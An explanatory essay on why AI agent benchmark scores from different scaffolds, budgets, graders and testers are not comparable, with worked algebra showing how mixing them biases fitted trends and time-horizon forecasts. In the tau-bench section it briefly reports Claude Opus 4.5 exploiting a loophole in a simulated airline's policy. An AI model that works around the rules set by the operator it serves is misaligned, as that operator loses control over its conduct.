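# How incomparable AI agent benchmark scores distort capability forecasts

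## What an agent score measures and how forecasters use it

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets the model act, see the results and continue. Companies and outside testers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt, and publish the success rates on leaderboards. Forecasters plot those rates by date and extend the trend to estimate when AI systems will be able to do a given kind of work. This method only works if different scores on the same benchmark measure the same thing.

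The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.1 gives a reason to doubt that they do. Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line work, and its team maintains a neutral agent program, Terminus 2, that can run models from different companies. Google and Anthropic also make agent programs of their own, Gemini CLI and Claude Code. In May 2026 the benchmark's team ran one model from each company both ways, and Terminal-Bench published these scores:

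| Model | In Terminus 2 | In its maker's own program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% ± 2.6 | 66.3% ± 2.7 (Gemini CLI) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1% ± 2.7 | 69.7% ± 2.7 (Claude Code) |

Gemini 3 Pro leads by 8.3 points when both models run in the common program, but Claude Opus 4.7 leads by 3.4 points when each runs in its maker's program. Claude's lead may be noise, because the error ranges of those two scores overlap, while Gemini's is well outside the error ranges. So Gemini's lead clearly disappeared when the software around the models changed, but it is less certain that Claude moved ahead.

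Newer models have since passed both. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, leads the archived leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* with 87.4% in OpenAI's Codex CLI. The older pair's scores are slightly revised there, but their order still depends on the program: 73.9% against 66.1% in Terminus 2, and 65.8% against 68.9% in the makers' programs. Readers cannot repeat this comparison with the published scores for a later version of the benchmark. The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists 23 models, each in only one program, usually its maker's and never Terminus 2.

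### One task from start to finish

*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the four parts of a Terminal-Bench task: a written instruction, a container (an isolated virtual computer with the files the task needs), a set of tests, and a reference solution that shows a valid approach. *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), a results page from the independent model-testing company Vals AI, reprints one instruction, which asks the agent to train a text classifier on a folder of Yelp reviews with the fastText library. The finished file must be smaller than 150 megabytes, reach an accuracy of at least 0.62 on a hidden test set, and be saved at a specified path.

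Terminus 2 sends this instruction to the language model. The model replies with keystrokes, which Terminus 2 types into a terminal session inside the container, and Terminus 2 then sends the text on the screen back to the model as the next input. The model might begin by listing the folder, then write a training script, run it, get a 400-megabyte file, and train again with smaller settings. The loop continues until the model marks the task as finished or the time runs out, and then the tests run. Vals AI gives credit only if every test passes, so a classifier with an accuracy of 0.61 gets no credit.

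Five parts of this procedure can differ between two runs of the same task.

The backbone is the language model inside the agent. The scaffold, often called a harness, is all the software around it: prompts, tools, memory, retries and the stopping rule. Terminus 2 has a single tool, the terminal session, and it also manages the model's memory, according to *Terminus-2* in the documentation for Harbor, the framework that runs the benchmark. When the model has room for fewer than 8,000 more tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), Terminus 2 pauses the work and calls the model three times. In the first call, the model summarizes the history so far. In the second, it is given only the summary and writes questions about what is missing. In the third, it answers those questions from the full history. The agent then continues with the shortened history. Another scaffold may drop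 old messages instead, or offer a file editor and a search tool, so the same backbone will have different information at the same point in the task.

The interaction budget is the limit on what the agent may use, in tokens, steps, time, money or attempts. Vals AI ran the original Terminal-Bench with a limit on turns and version 2.1 with a limit on time. A time limit hurts slow models more, while a turn limit hurts models that work in many small steps more. The number of attempts can matter even more. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, from the chance that all k succeed. An agent that succeeds on 75% of single attempts can also be accurately described as scoring 98%, its chance of at least one success in three attempts, or 42%, its chance of succeeding in all three.

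The test environment is the container and the machine that runs it, including the machine's memory, processor and network connection. Version 2.1 of the benchmark was made largely to fix problems with this environment. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, including nine that relied on outside software or data that had changed since the team built them, and eight that allowed too little time, memory or processing power for a valid solution to finish consistently. The repairs helped some agents more than others. According to Snorkel AI, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 58.0% to 70.1% in Claude Code but only from 62.9% to 63.8% in Terminus 2, so Claude Code replaced Terminus 2 as the higher-scoring scaffold for that model.

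The last part is the grader, which determines what counts as success. In one task of version 2.0, the instructions required a query in PostgreSQL, a database language, but the tests checked for the output of a different one, Spark SQL. An agent could therefore fail because it followed the instructions.

The combination of all five is a configuration, and a benchmark score belongs to a configuration. Anthropic makes the narrower point that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. Terminal-Bench's version numbers follow a similar rule. Any change to the tasks, the tools or the machine's resources requires running the agents again, while a change to the grader alone requires only regrading the old attempts. The maintainers introduced this scheme with version 3.0 and explained it in the announcement of version 4.0. Version 4.0 gives agents a flat eight hours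 per task, so that frontier models rarely if ever hit the limit.

### The benchmarks that recur

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks that human reviewers selected from a larger collection of real bug reports and feature requests in Python projects on GitHub. An agent passes a task if its code change fixes the failing tests without breaking others. The default view on the SWE-bench site shows results for models that were all run in the same small scaffold, mini-SWE-agent.

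SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the company Scale AI, has 731 tasks in its public set. Morph, a software vendor that follows the benchmark's leaderboard, says the scores come from single attempts in a standardized scaffold.

Terminal-Bench began in May 2025 with 80 tasks and has had several versions since, including 3.0 and 4.0 in July and August 2026. Version 2.1, with 89 tasks, has the most useful public record for comparing scaffolds.

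GAIA consists of complex questions that an agent answers by combining web search with reasoning. It tests research rather than programming, so scaffolds for it supply search tools.

Tau-bench simulates customer service for shops and airlines, with a second language model playing the customer. A flight-booking problem in its successor, tau2-bench, shows the limits of a grader. The benchmark marked Claude Opus 4.5 as failing the problem because the model had found a loophole in the airline's policy that, in Anthropic's view, served the customer better.

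The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a shared system for running agents on many benchmarks, including GAIA, the airline part of tau-bench and a short version of SWE-bench Verified. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used it for 21,730 runs of 9 models on 9 benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They built it because only two of the nine benchmarks had existing results for four or more of their models in the same scaffold.

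### Four ways for scores to mismatch

Changes to environments and graders usually come with a new version number, so forecasters can at least see that something has changed. But four other mismatches can occur between scores in the same leaderboard column, or in a chart compiled from several sources.

- Different backbones. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 board Claude Code scores 83.1% with Claude Fable 5 inside it and 58.7% with GLM 5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. "Claude Code's score" is therefore not a quantity that anyone can track over time unless the backbone comes with it.
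- Different scaffolds. The same board has GPT-5.5 at 78.2% in Terminus 2 and 83.4% in Codex CLI. Vals AI found the opposite order, 76.4% in Terminus 2 and 57.3% in Codex. Its Codex runs were also much shorter, at 3 minutes 22 seconds per task against 7 minutes 7 seconds, so something besides the scaffold's name probably differed between the two testers.
- Different budgets. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6.1 Sol scores 58.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 57.9%, which looks like a tie. The full evaluation cost about $600 for the first model and $6,200 for the second, and the board has no score for either model at the other's level of spending.
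- Unverified reporting. A self-reported score comes from the developer, and nobody else has re-run it. For GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figure as 88.0%, while the benchmark's team measured 83.4% in OpenAI's own scaffold. Anthropic, a competitor, obtained about 81% in mini-SWE-agent.

The examples combine differences that the labels separate. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.5 come from different testers using different scaffolds, so we cannot tell from them how much each difference contributed to the gap. Independent runs also disagree. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 91.4% on the model's highest effort setting, while Vals AI lists it at 85.0% with the Terminus 2 scaffold.

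### From scores to a forecast

To make a basic trend forecast, forecasters collect scores by release date, keep the best one at each date, fit a curve through them, and extend the curve into the future. The archived Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard has enough data to try this method.

Forecasters also have to check what a leaderboard's dates refer to. Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard dates its Gemini 3 Pro entry 1 May 2026, apparently the day of the run, while Snorkel AI's copy gives 18 November 2025, the day Google released the model. A forecaster who took the first date as the release date would place the model more than five months late.

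When the entries on the archived board are sorted by release date, four set a record: Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 (73.9%), GPT-5.5 in April 2026 (83.2%), Claude Fable 5 in June (83.8%) and GPT-6 Astra in September (87.4%). A frontier trend is a line through such record scores. These four records come from three different scaffolds. Gemini 3 Pro ran in Terminus 2, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, and the two OpenAI models in Codex CLI. Selecting top scores in this way is common. The research group Epoch AI charts every run on its Terminal-Bench page, but its leaderboard and model pages keep only the best combination of agent and model for each model version.

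A straight line through the percentages would soon pass 100%. Forecasters can avoid this by converting each success rate p into its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper limit. On that scale the four records climb from 1.04 to 1.94, and the best-fitting straight line rises by about 0.09 a month. The line reaches 2.94, the logit of a 95% success rate, in late July 2027, which is the forecast date. Four points are thin evidence for a forecast, though the method would be the same with more.

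Benchmarks become too easy before the forecast dates arrive. Terminal-Bench replaced version 2.1 with version 3.0 because scores had bunched together near the top. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 but 33.8% on version 3.0, so a trend in percentages can't continue from one version to the next. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by the time a skilled person needs to complete them, a unit that can carry over to a harder set of tasks.

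### The time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the agent succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

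To estimate it, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable timings and uses experts' estimates. Agents then attempt each task several times. For each agent METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time t rises:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

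Two numbers describe the agent. The length of task at which it succeeds half the time is h, and β is the steepness with which its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Setting the left side to a chosen probability p and solving for t gives the formula that METR uses for any level of reliability:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1 and the horizon is h. For p = 0.8 the bracket equals 1/4. METR estimated h for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. If β is 0.6, a round value roughly in line with METR's results for that model, then (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 0.10, and the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. If β were 1, the same 12 hours would give an 80% horizon of 3 hours. The 50% horizon alone therefore does not determine how reliable the agent is on shorter work.

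A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks whose length is close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The formula also assumes that a task's difficulty for the agent rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found the relation close to linear except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Getting from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. A forecaster who treats every doubling of the horizon as an equal step is relying on an assumption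 that holds over only part of the range.

Forecasts from time horizons use the same method as before, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of the logit. The slope of the line gives the doubling time of the best available horizon. METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at 196 days when it refitted its trend in January. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast from that same month, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours. At 196 days per doubling, five hours in mid-January becomes about 17 by the end of December, and Cotra's extrapolation came to somewhat less than 20. Because recent progress might have been faster than the long-run trend, Cotra raised the central guess to 24 hours.

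The points on such a line are uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because its suite had few very long tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal's account of that update in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the suite now includes much longer tasks, models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

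METR runs the models itself, so its trend line contains no self-reported scores, but it does not use the same scaffold for every model. Before each measurement, its staff try the new model on a small development set of tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it (a plain loop for one model, Claude Code or Codex for another) and correct spurious failures. This work is called elicitation, and its aim is to get the best performance out of a given model. The staff then launch the main runs, up to a token and time limit, and check afterwards whether the token budget was large enough. Two neighbouring points on METR's trend line can therefore come from different scaffolds, even when METR ran both models on the same tasks.

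## How a mismatch between scores changes a fitted trend

Combining scores from different scaffolds can distort a trend line. The amount of distortion depends on how large the difference between scaffolds is relative to the pace of progress, and on whether the stronger scaffolds are mostly at one end of the line.

### A score as capability plus an offset

Convert each benchmark score into logits and write it as

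y = a + b·t + u + e

where t is the model's release date in years. The part a + b·t is what the best backbone of that date would score in a fixed reference configuration, so b is the yearly progress of the backbones. The offset u is what the configuration behind the published score added or took away. The noise e is luck, and a repeat of the run or a different draw of similar tasks would change it.

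Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, fitted a model of nearly this form to public results from four coding benchmarks. The logit of an agent's chance of solving a task equals the backbone's ability plus the scaffold's ability minus the task's difficulty. They then predicted results for pairs of backbone and scaffold that were missing from the fitting data, although each backbone and scaffold appeared there in other pairs. On SWE-bench Verified, a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure 93% of the time. The figure was 95% for a model fitted to all the results, including the hidden ones, and 85% for predictions based only on the tasks' average success rates. Adding backbone and scaffold abilities therefore predicts results well, at least on those data.

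The offsets can be as large as the step from one model to its successor. In the same estimates, the scaffold Terminus 2 has an ability of −0.49 and the scaffold ForgeCode has 0.77, a gap of 1.26 logits. Claude Opus 4.6 is only 0.73 logits above Claude Opus 4.5. The individual figures are rough because 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once in the data.

An offset also depends on the rest of the configuration. The estimates put Claude Code below Terminus 2 based on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher with Claude Code on the repaired tasks in version 2.1. Ge and colleagues warn that simply adding an offset may stop working as companies train more models alongside specialized scaffolds.

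### Constant, rising and random offsets

Suppose first that every score on the line has the same offset. The line reaches a target level L at the date

t* = (L − a − u) / b

so the offset moves the date forward by u/b and leaves the slope alone. With progress of 1.5 logits a year, an offset of 0.8 logits brings the date forward by 0.53 years, or a little over six months. If progress were twice as fast, the same offset would be worth about three months. Percentages make such offsets hard to recognize: 0.8 logits lifts a score of 50% to 69%, but a score of 90% only to 95%.

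Now let the offset vary from score to score. The least-squares slope is Cov(t, y)/Var(t), the covariance of dates and scores divided by the variance of the dates. Substituting the formula for y gives

fitted slope = b + Cov(t, u)/Var(t) + Cov(t, e)/Var(t)

The last term averages to zero if luck is unrelated to the date. If later scores tend to come from stronger configurations, the middle term does not average to zero. When the offset grows by a steady c logits a year, the middle term equals c, and the fitted slope includes the improvement in scaffolds as if it came from the backbones.

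A mismatch can bias the fitted slope in either direction. Developers raise the slope when they test each new model in a scaffold tuned for it, with a larger budget than last year's. But outsiders have had more time to find a scaffold that suits an old model, so a new model tested in the week of its release may look worse than it is, which would lower the slope.

If the offsets have no connection with the date, they act mainly as extra noise. The slope is right on average, but its standard error becomes the square root of (σu² + σe²)/Σ(t − t̄)², where σu and σe are the standard deviations of the offsets and the luck, and t̄ is the average date. If the offsets do not average to zero, they also shift the whole line, as a constant offset would, which makes the forecast date wrong but does not bias the slope. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing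 the Harness* that scaffold effects do not cancel out over many benchmarks, because their average is not zero.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, five scores are spaced half a year apart. The backbone models start at −1 logit and improve by 1.5 logits a year. The first three scores come from a plain scaffold, and the last two come from a tuned one that adds 0.8 logits.

| Year | In the plain scaffold | Published score | Published score in percent |
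|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 26.9% |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 43.8% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 62.2% |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 2.05 | 88.6% |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 94.3% |

The dates lie −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 years from their average, and the squares of these distances add up to 2.5. Multiplying each distance by its offset and adding gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.2. The bias in the slope is therefore 1.2/2.5 = 0.48, and the fitted slope is 1.98 instead of 1.5. The fitted line starts at −1.16 logits in year 0, which gives these dates:

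| Target | Plain scaffold throughout | Tuned scaffold throughout | Line through the mixed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.13 years | 1.60 years | 1.70 years |
| 97% | 2.98 years | 2.45 years | 2.34 years |
| 99% | 3.73 years | 3.20 years | 2.91 years |

The mixed line reaches 90% between the dates given by the two true lines. But it is steeper than both, and it crosses the higher one in year 2, at the last data point. For every target above that crossing, the mixed line gives an earlier date than either scaffold would, and the error grows as the forecast extends further ahead.

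The mixed line fits the five scores closely (R² = 0.98), so a forecaster who looked only at the chart would see steady, fast progress and no sign of the mismatch. Running a single model in both scaffolds would have revealed the 0.8 difference between them.

In a short series, tuned scores can distort the trend even if they occur at random. Two tuned scores can fall on the same five dates in ten ways. Over the ten arrangements, the fitted slope averages exactly 1.5, the true value, but it ranges from 1.02, when the two earliest scores are tuned, to 1.98, when the two latest are. Only two of the ten arrangements give the true slope.

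Real frontier series are often this short. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 trend fitted earlier uses four records, starting with Gemini 3 Pro's 73.9% in Terminus 2. If a forecaster had only that model's score in Gemini CLI, 65.8%, the first point would be 0.39 logits lower. With the other three records unchanged, the fitted slope would be nearly 50% steeper.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem when they forecast SWE-bench Verified scores. They ran 17 models in one simple scaffold with a cap of 50 messages and 2 million tokens, and fitted one trend to those scores alone. They fitted a second trend to their own scores combined with the best results on public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in their scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one, an offset of 1.2 logits. They acknowledge that the scaffolds in the second trend almost always differ from one point to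 the next. The second trend reaches 90% nearly two years before the first, but the two dates alone do not show how much of that gap came from a higher level and how much from a different slope.

### Why the best score overstates the best system

A frontier trend adds its own bias because forecasters select its points for their high scores, which favours agents that were lucky as well as agents that are good.

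If n equally good agents have scores that differ only by independent, normally distributed noise, the best score will on average be higher than the true value. The expected excess is 0.56 standard deviations of the noise for n = 2, 1.54 for n = 10 and 2.25 for n = 50.

If the number of entries, n, stays the same, the overstatement is a constant offset and moves the forecast date only a little. If the leaderboard grows, the overstatement grows too, and the increase looks like progress. Suppose a leaderboard grows from 2 entries to 50 in two years, and all the agents are equally good. Suppose also that the noise in each score is 0.25 logits, about the sampling error of a 75% score on 89 tasks. The top score then rises by (2.25 − 0.56) × 0.25 = 0.42 logits without any improvement in the agents. That is 0.21 logits a year, or 14% of the true slope in the worked example.

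This is an upper range, because real entries are neither independent nor equally good. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect from task-level results. They repeatedly drew smaller sets of tasks from a benchmark, ranked the agents again on each set, and measured how far the winner's score on that set exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled this excess down to estimate the effect at the benchmark's full size. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries and 500 tasks, they estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. With ten independent, equally good agents, the score would have been about 2.8 points too high, but real agents tend to fail on the same tasks, so they share much of their luck.

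The overstatement is larger on smaller benchmarks. On the airline part of tau2-bench, which has 50 tasks, the correction was 3.1 points. The overstatement is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

Xu and colleagues checked their method by ranking agents on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring the winner on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 points to 0.7. The correction accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for luck in a single run or a developer's decision about which runs to publish.

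*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a company could privately test several variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, and publish only the best. This can matter because outsiders see a single entry and don't know how many variants were tested. In simulations, the expected top rating rose with the number of variants.

Keeping only record scores can also turn a random scaffold offset into one that rises over time. On a full leaderboard, strong and weak scaffolds may be spread evenly over time, which is harmless. But the top entry is likely to combine a strong scaffold with a strong backbone, and more so as the number of scaffolds grows. Unlike gains from luck, this part of the gain should remain when the agents are re-run.

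### From a factor in the time horizon to months

For time horizons, mismatches come as factors: one choice of scaffold or method gives a horizon k times as long as another. If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows as h₀·2^(t/D). Multiplying every horizon by k adds log₂(k) doublings, so the date for any target moves by

D × log₂(k)

The table uses two doubling times: METR's long-run 196 days, and the 3.6 months that Faisal reports from METR's November update.

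| Factor k | Shift at 196 days per doubling | Shift at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2.1 months | 1.2 months |
| 1.5 | 3.8 months | 2.1 months |
| 2 | 6.4 months | 3.6 months |
| 2.3 | 7.7 months | 4.3 months |
| 10 | 21.4 months | 12.0 months |

Factors of this size do occur. In a note on the limits of its time horizons, METR (2026) put their error bars at about a factor of 2 in each direction, and more for the newest models. Different conventions for timing the human workers could account for a factor of more than 1.25. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between workers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

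In the horizon formula, the logit of success is β(ln h − ln t), so an offset of u on every task multiplies the horizon by e^(u/β), which is the rule "offset divided by slope" in other units. With the earlier round value of β = 0.6, the 0.8 logits of the worked example make the horizon 3.8 times as long, or about a year of growth at 196 days per doubling. However, on the nearly flat stretch that Fithian found between about 2 and 30 minutes, a small gain in ability can multiply the horizon by a large factor.

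All this assumes that k is the same for every model. If k grows over time, the fitted doubling time is wrong too. METR corrected an error of this kind in March 2026. A term in its fitting procedure had made the curves too shallow, and removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but earlier models' by less. Suppose such an error grew steadily over two years, from zero to a 25% overstatement. With a true doubling time of 196 days, horizons would double 3.7 times in those two years, and the error would add the equivalent of another 0.3 doublings. The fitted doubling time would then be 180 days, and the forecast would be further off with each year of extrapolation.

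An error in a trend's slope can easily move a forecast date more than an error in its level. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the original time-horizon paper, extrapolated to when AI could complete tasks that take a person a month. The long-run trend gave an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030, while the faster trend of 2024–2025 gave a date as early as the beginning of 2027. Doubling every horizon, which changes the level but not the slope, would have moved the date by only about seven months.

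METR therefore trusts the slope more than any one model's horizon. Its tasks range in length over a factor of about 10,000, so even timing errors that grow with task length should have little effect on the long-run doubling time. ErnestScribbler similarly found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. Both name an exception consistent with the algebra. METR has no human timings for most of its longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models, so a consistent error in those tasks' lengths could create a false acceleration in 2025 or hide a real one. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger workers had taken the harder tasks, which would have the same effect.

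### Rankings and trends

A mismatch too small to matter for a trend can still change a ranking. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5's Terminal-Bench 2.1 record by 0.6 points, or 0.04 logits, and a small difference in scaffold or budget could have reversed their order. But at 0.09 logits a month, 0.04 logits is about two weeks of progress, which a forecaster can ignore.

The winner's luck on SWE-bench Verified is a similar case. The top score there rose 13 times during 2025, and Xu and colleagues point out that seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9 points by which the current leaders are overstated. This matters for deciding which model is first, but it moves a forecast by less than two weeks, because 0.9 points near 79% is only about 0.05 logits and the trend is 1.5 logits a year. METR says of its own chart that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous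 best. At 196 days per doubling, those leads correspond to 27 and 52 days of progress.

A trend can be biased even when scores from the same period are comparable, and this bias is easier to miss. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) splits the variation in agent scores into parts for models, scaffolds, tasks and their combinations. A scaffold effect that is equal for all models drops out of the paper's formula for the reliability of a model ranking, because it doesn't change the order. Only effects that help some models more than others remain. Suppose a leaderboard moves every new entry to a better scaffold from a certain date. Comparisons among the new entries are fair, and so are comparisons among the old ones, but the trend through both groups has the full bias of the worked example. A common scaffold prevents this bias only if it stays the same for the whole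 period.

### Forecasting a model or the best available system

So far the offset has counted as an error. One can object that it reflects real progress, because people use agents, not bare models, and AI systems become more capable when a better scaffold or a larger budget lets them get more work done. Zhang and colleagues agree that scaffold improvements are real gains for whoever deploys the agent, but they argue that a comparison between models still has to isolate what the model contributes.

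Whether a forecaster should remove a configuration's offset depends on what they want to predict. To predict how fast training improves the backbones, or what next year's model will do inside a company's existing software, they should remove the offset and use a + b·t for a fixed configuration. To predict when any agent will be able to do a certain job, or when a dangerous capability will first exist, they should keep it, adding the offset of the best configuration available at each date to a + b·t.

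On the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues analysed, the same data supported a ranking of complete agents more reliably than a ranking of the underlying models. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for agents and between 0.15 and 0.84 for models, on a scale where 1 means that the order would hold fully under new conditions of the same kind.

The mixed line can still be wrong when the goal is to forecast the best available system. Suppose the tuned scaffold in the worked example was invented in year 1.5, so the five published scores accurately record the best system at each date. The scaffold produced a single jump of 0.8 logits, but the mixed line includes that jump in its yearly rate. If scaffolds improve no further, the best system reaches 97% after 2.45 years, not 2.34. Predicting the earlier date requires a separate assumption that scaffolds will keep adding about half a logit every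 year.

Suppose instead that the tuned scaffold existed from the start but nobody had tried it on the older models. Then the best available system in the first year was better than its published scores, and its true slope was 1.5 throughout, so the steeper line is wrong for both forecasters. To tell these two histories apart, a forecaster needs to know when a technique became available, but leaderboards usually record only when someone submitted a result with it.

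Which system counts as the best available also depends on the budget. Claude Fable 5.1 nearly tied with GPT-6.1 Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but its score cost about ten times as much to produce, so the best system for $600 and the best system for $6,000 may follow different trends. Where scores have risen because developers spent more on each task, the trend continues only if someone keeps increasing the spending.

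METR's trend line falls between the two kinds of forecast. A forecaster can read it as the progress of models under moderate, competent elicitation, provided that METR's effort and budgets have stayed roughly in proportion to what each model could use. The line does not show models in a fixed scaffold, because METR's staff choose a scaffold for each model, and it does not show the best that anyone could achieve, because the staff have limited time and token budgets.

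## Experiments that change only the scaffold

Researchers can directly measure how much a scaffold affects scores by running the same model in two scaffolds on the same tasks. In some published experiments, changing the scaffold moved a model's score by more than 20 percentage points, while in others the score changed about as much as it did between two runs in the same scaffold.

### Experiments that found large differences

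The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (Kapoor et al.) provides the widest set of paired comparisons. It compares scaffolds built for one benchmark with a generalist scaffold that uses the same prompts and tools on every benchmark. On the short version of SWE-bench Verified, the specialist scaffold scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons with the same model. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of research papers, it scored higher in 9 of 12. If the two kinds of scaffold were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would happen by chance about 0.6% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 9 to 3 about 15% of the time. These counts show which kind of scaffold tends to score higher, but estimating by how much takes a regression on the full data.

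The leaderboard also has two scaffolds for Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites. Claude models did better in BrowserUse, which controls the browser through an automation library, and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Because the better scaffold depends on the model, a forecaster can't correct for the difference by adding a fixed number of points for each scaffold.

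On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. With 500 tasks, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 3 points at most, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain gaps this large. But these are the largest gaps found for each model, and a typical change of scaffold will matter less.

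Starace (2026) registered four predictions before collecting any data for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. Five models each attempted 139 GAIA questions three times in each of three scaffolds, and 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished. The first scaffold was ReAct, a plain loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan and then carried it out. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold. Level 2 questions are harder than Level 1.

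| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2, counting API errors as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The predictions fared as follows:

- At least one model would have a gap of 10 points or more at Level 1. This held, because Haiku's gap was well above that.
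- Stronger models would have smaller gaps. This held for the Claude models at Level 1 but failed at Level 2, where Opus scored 84% with the planner, actor and rater and 56% in ReAct. Scaffold effects did differ among models (p < 0.0001), but not in the predicted direction.
- The planner, actor and rater would beat ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1. At Level 2 this held for the Claude models, while the intervals for Gemini and GPT-5.5 included zero. At Level 1 only Sonnet went against the prediction.
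- Planning first would help most on questions with attached documents. This failed. The pattern appeared in one of ten combinations of model and level, and it disappeared when Starace left out runs affected by an API fault.

That fault also makes the 28-point figure less certain. Anthropic's web-fetching service returned an error code that the evaluation software could not read, which broke many Claude runs in the two structured scaffolds. If the broken runs count as failures, Opus's gap is 14 points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 22. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds: a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor. The gap is still a scaffold effect, but the experiment cannot show that planning or reviewing caused it. The 6-point gap for GPT-5.5 is weak evidence of any effect, because the best score minus the worst would usually be positive by chance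 even if the scaffold made no difference.

Smaller experiments have found similar gaps, but with much weaker evidence. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o in the four scaffolds that come with tau-bench, running each combination once on each of 15 tasks. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 0.267, or 4 tasks out of 15, and GPT-4o tied with Sonnet in one scaffold but finished last in another. None of these differences was statistically significant. Even if one scaffold had solved four tasks that the other failed, and failed none that the other solved, chance would produce a result that one-sided one time in eight. One of the four scaffolds also appears to be the few-shot scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues dropped from their own results after finding benchmark tasks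 among its worked examples.

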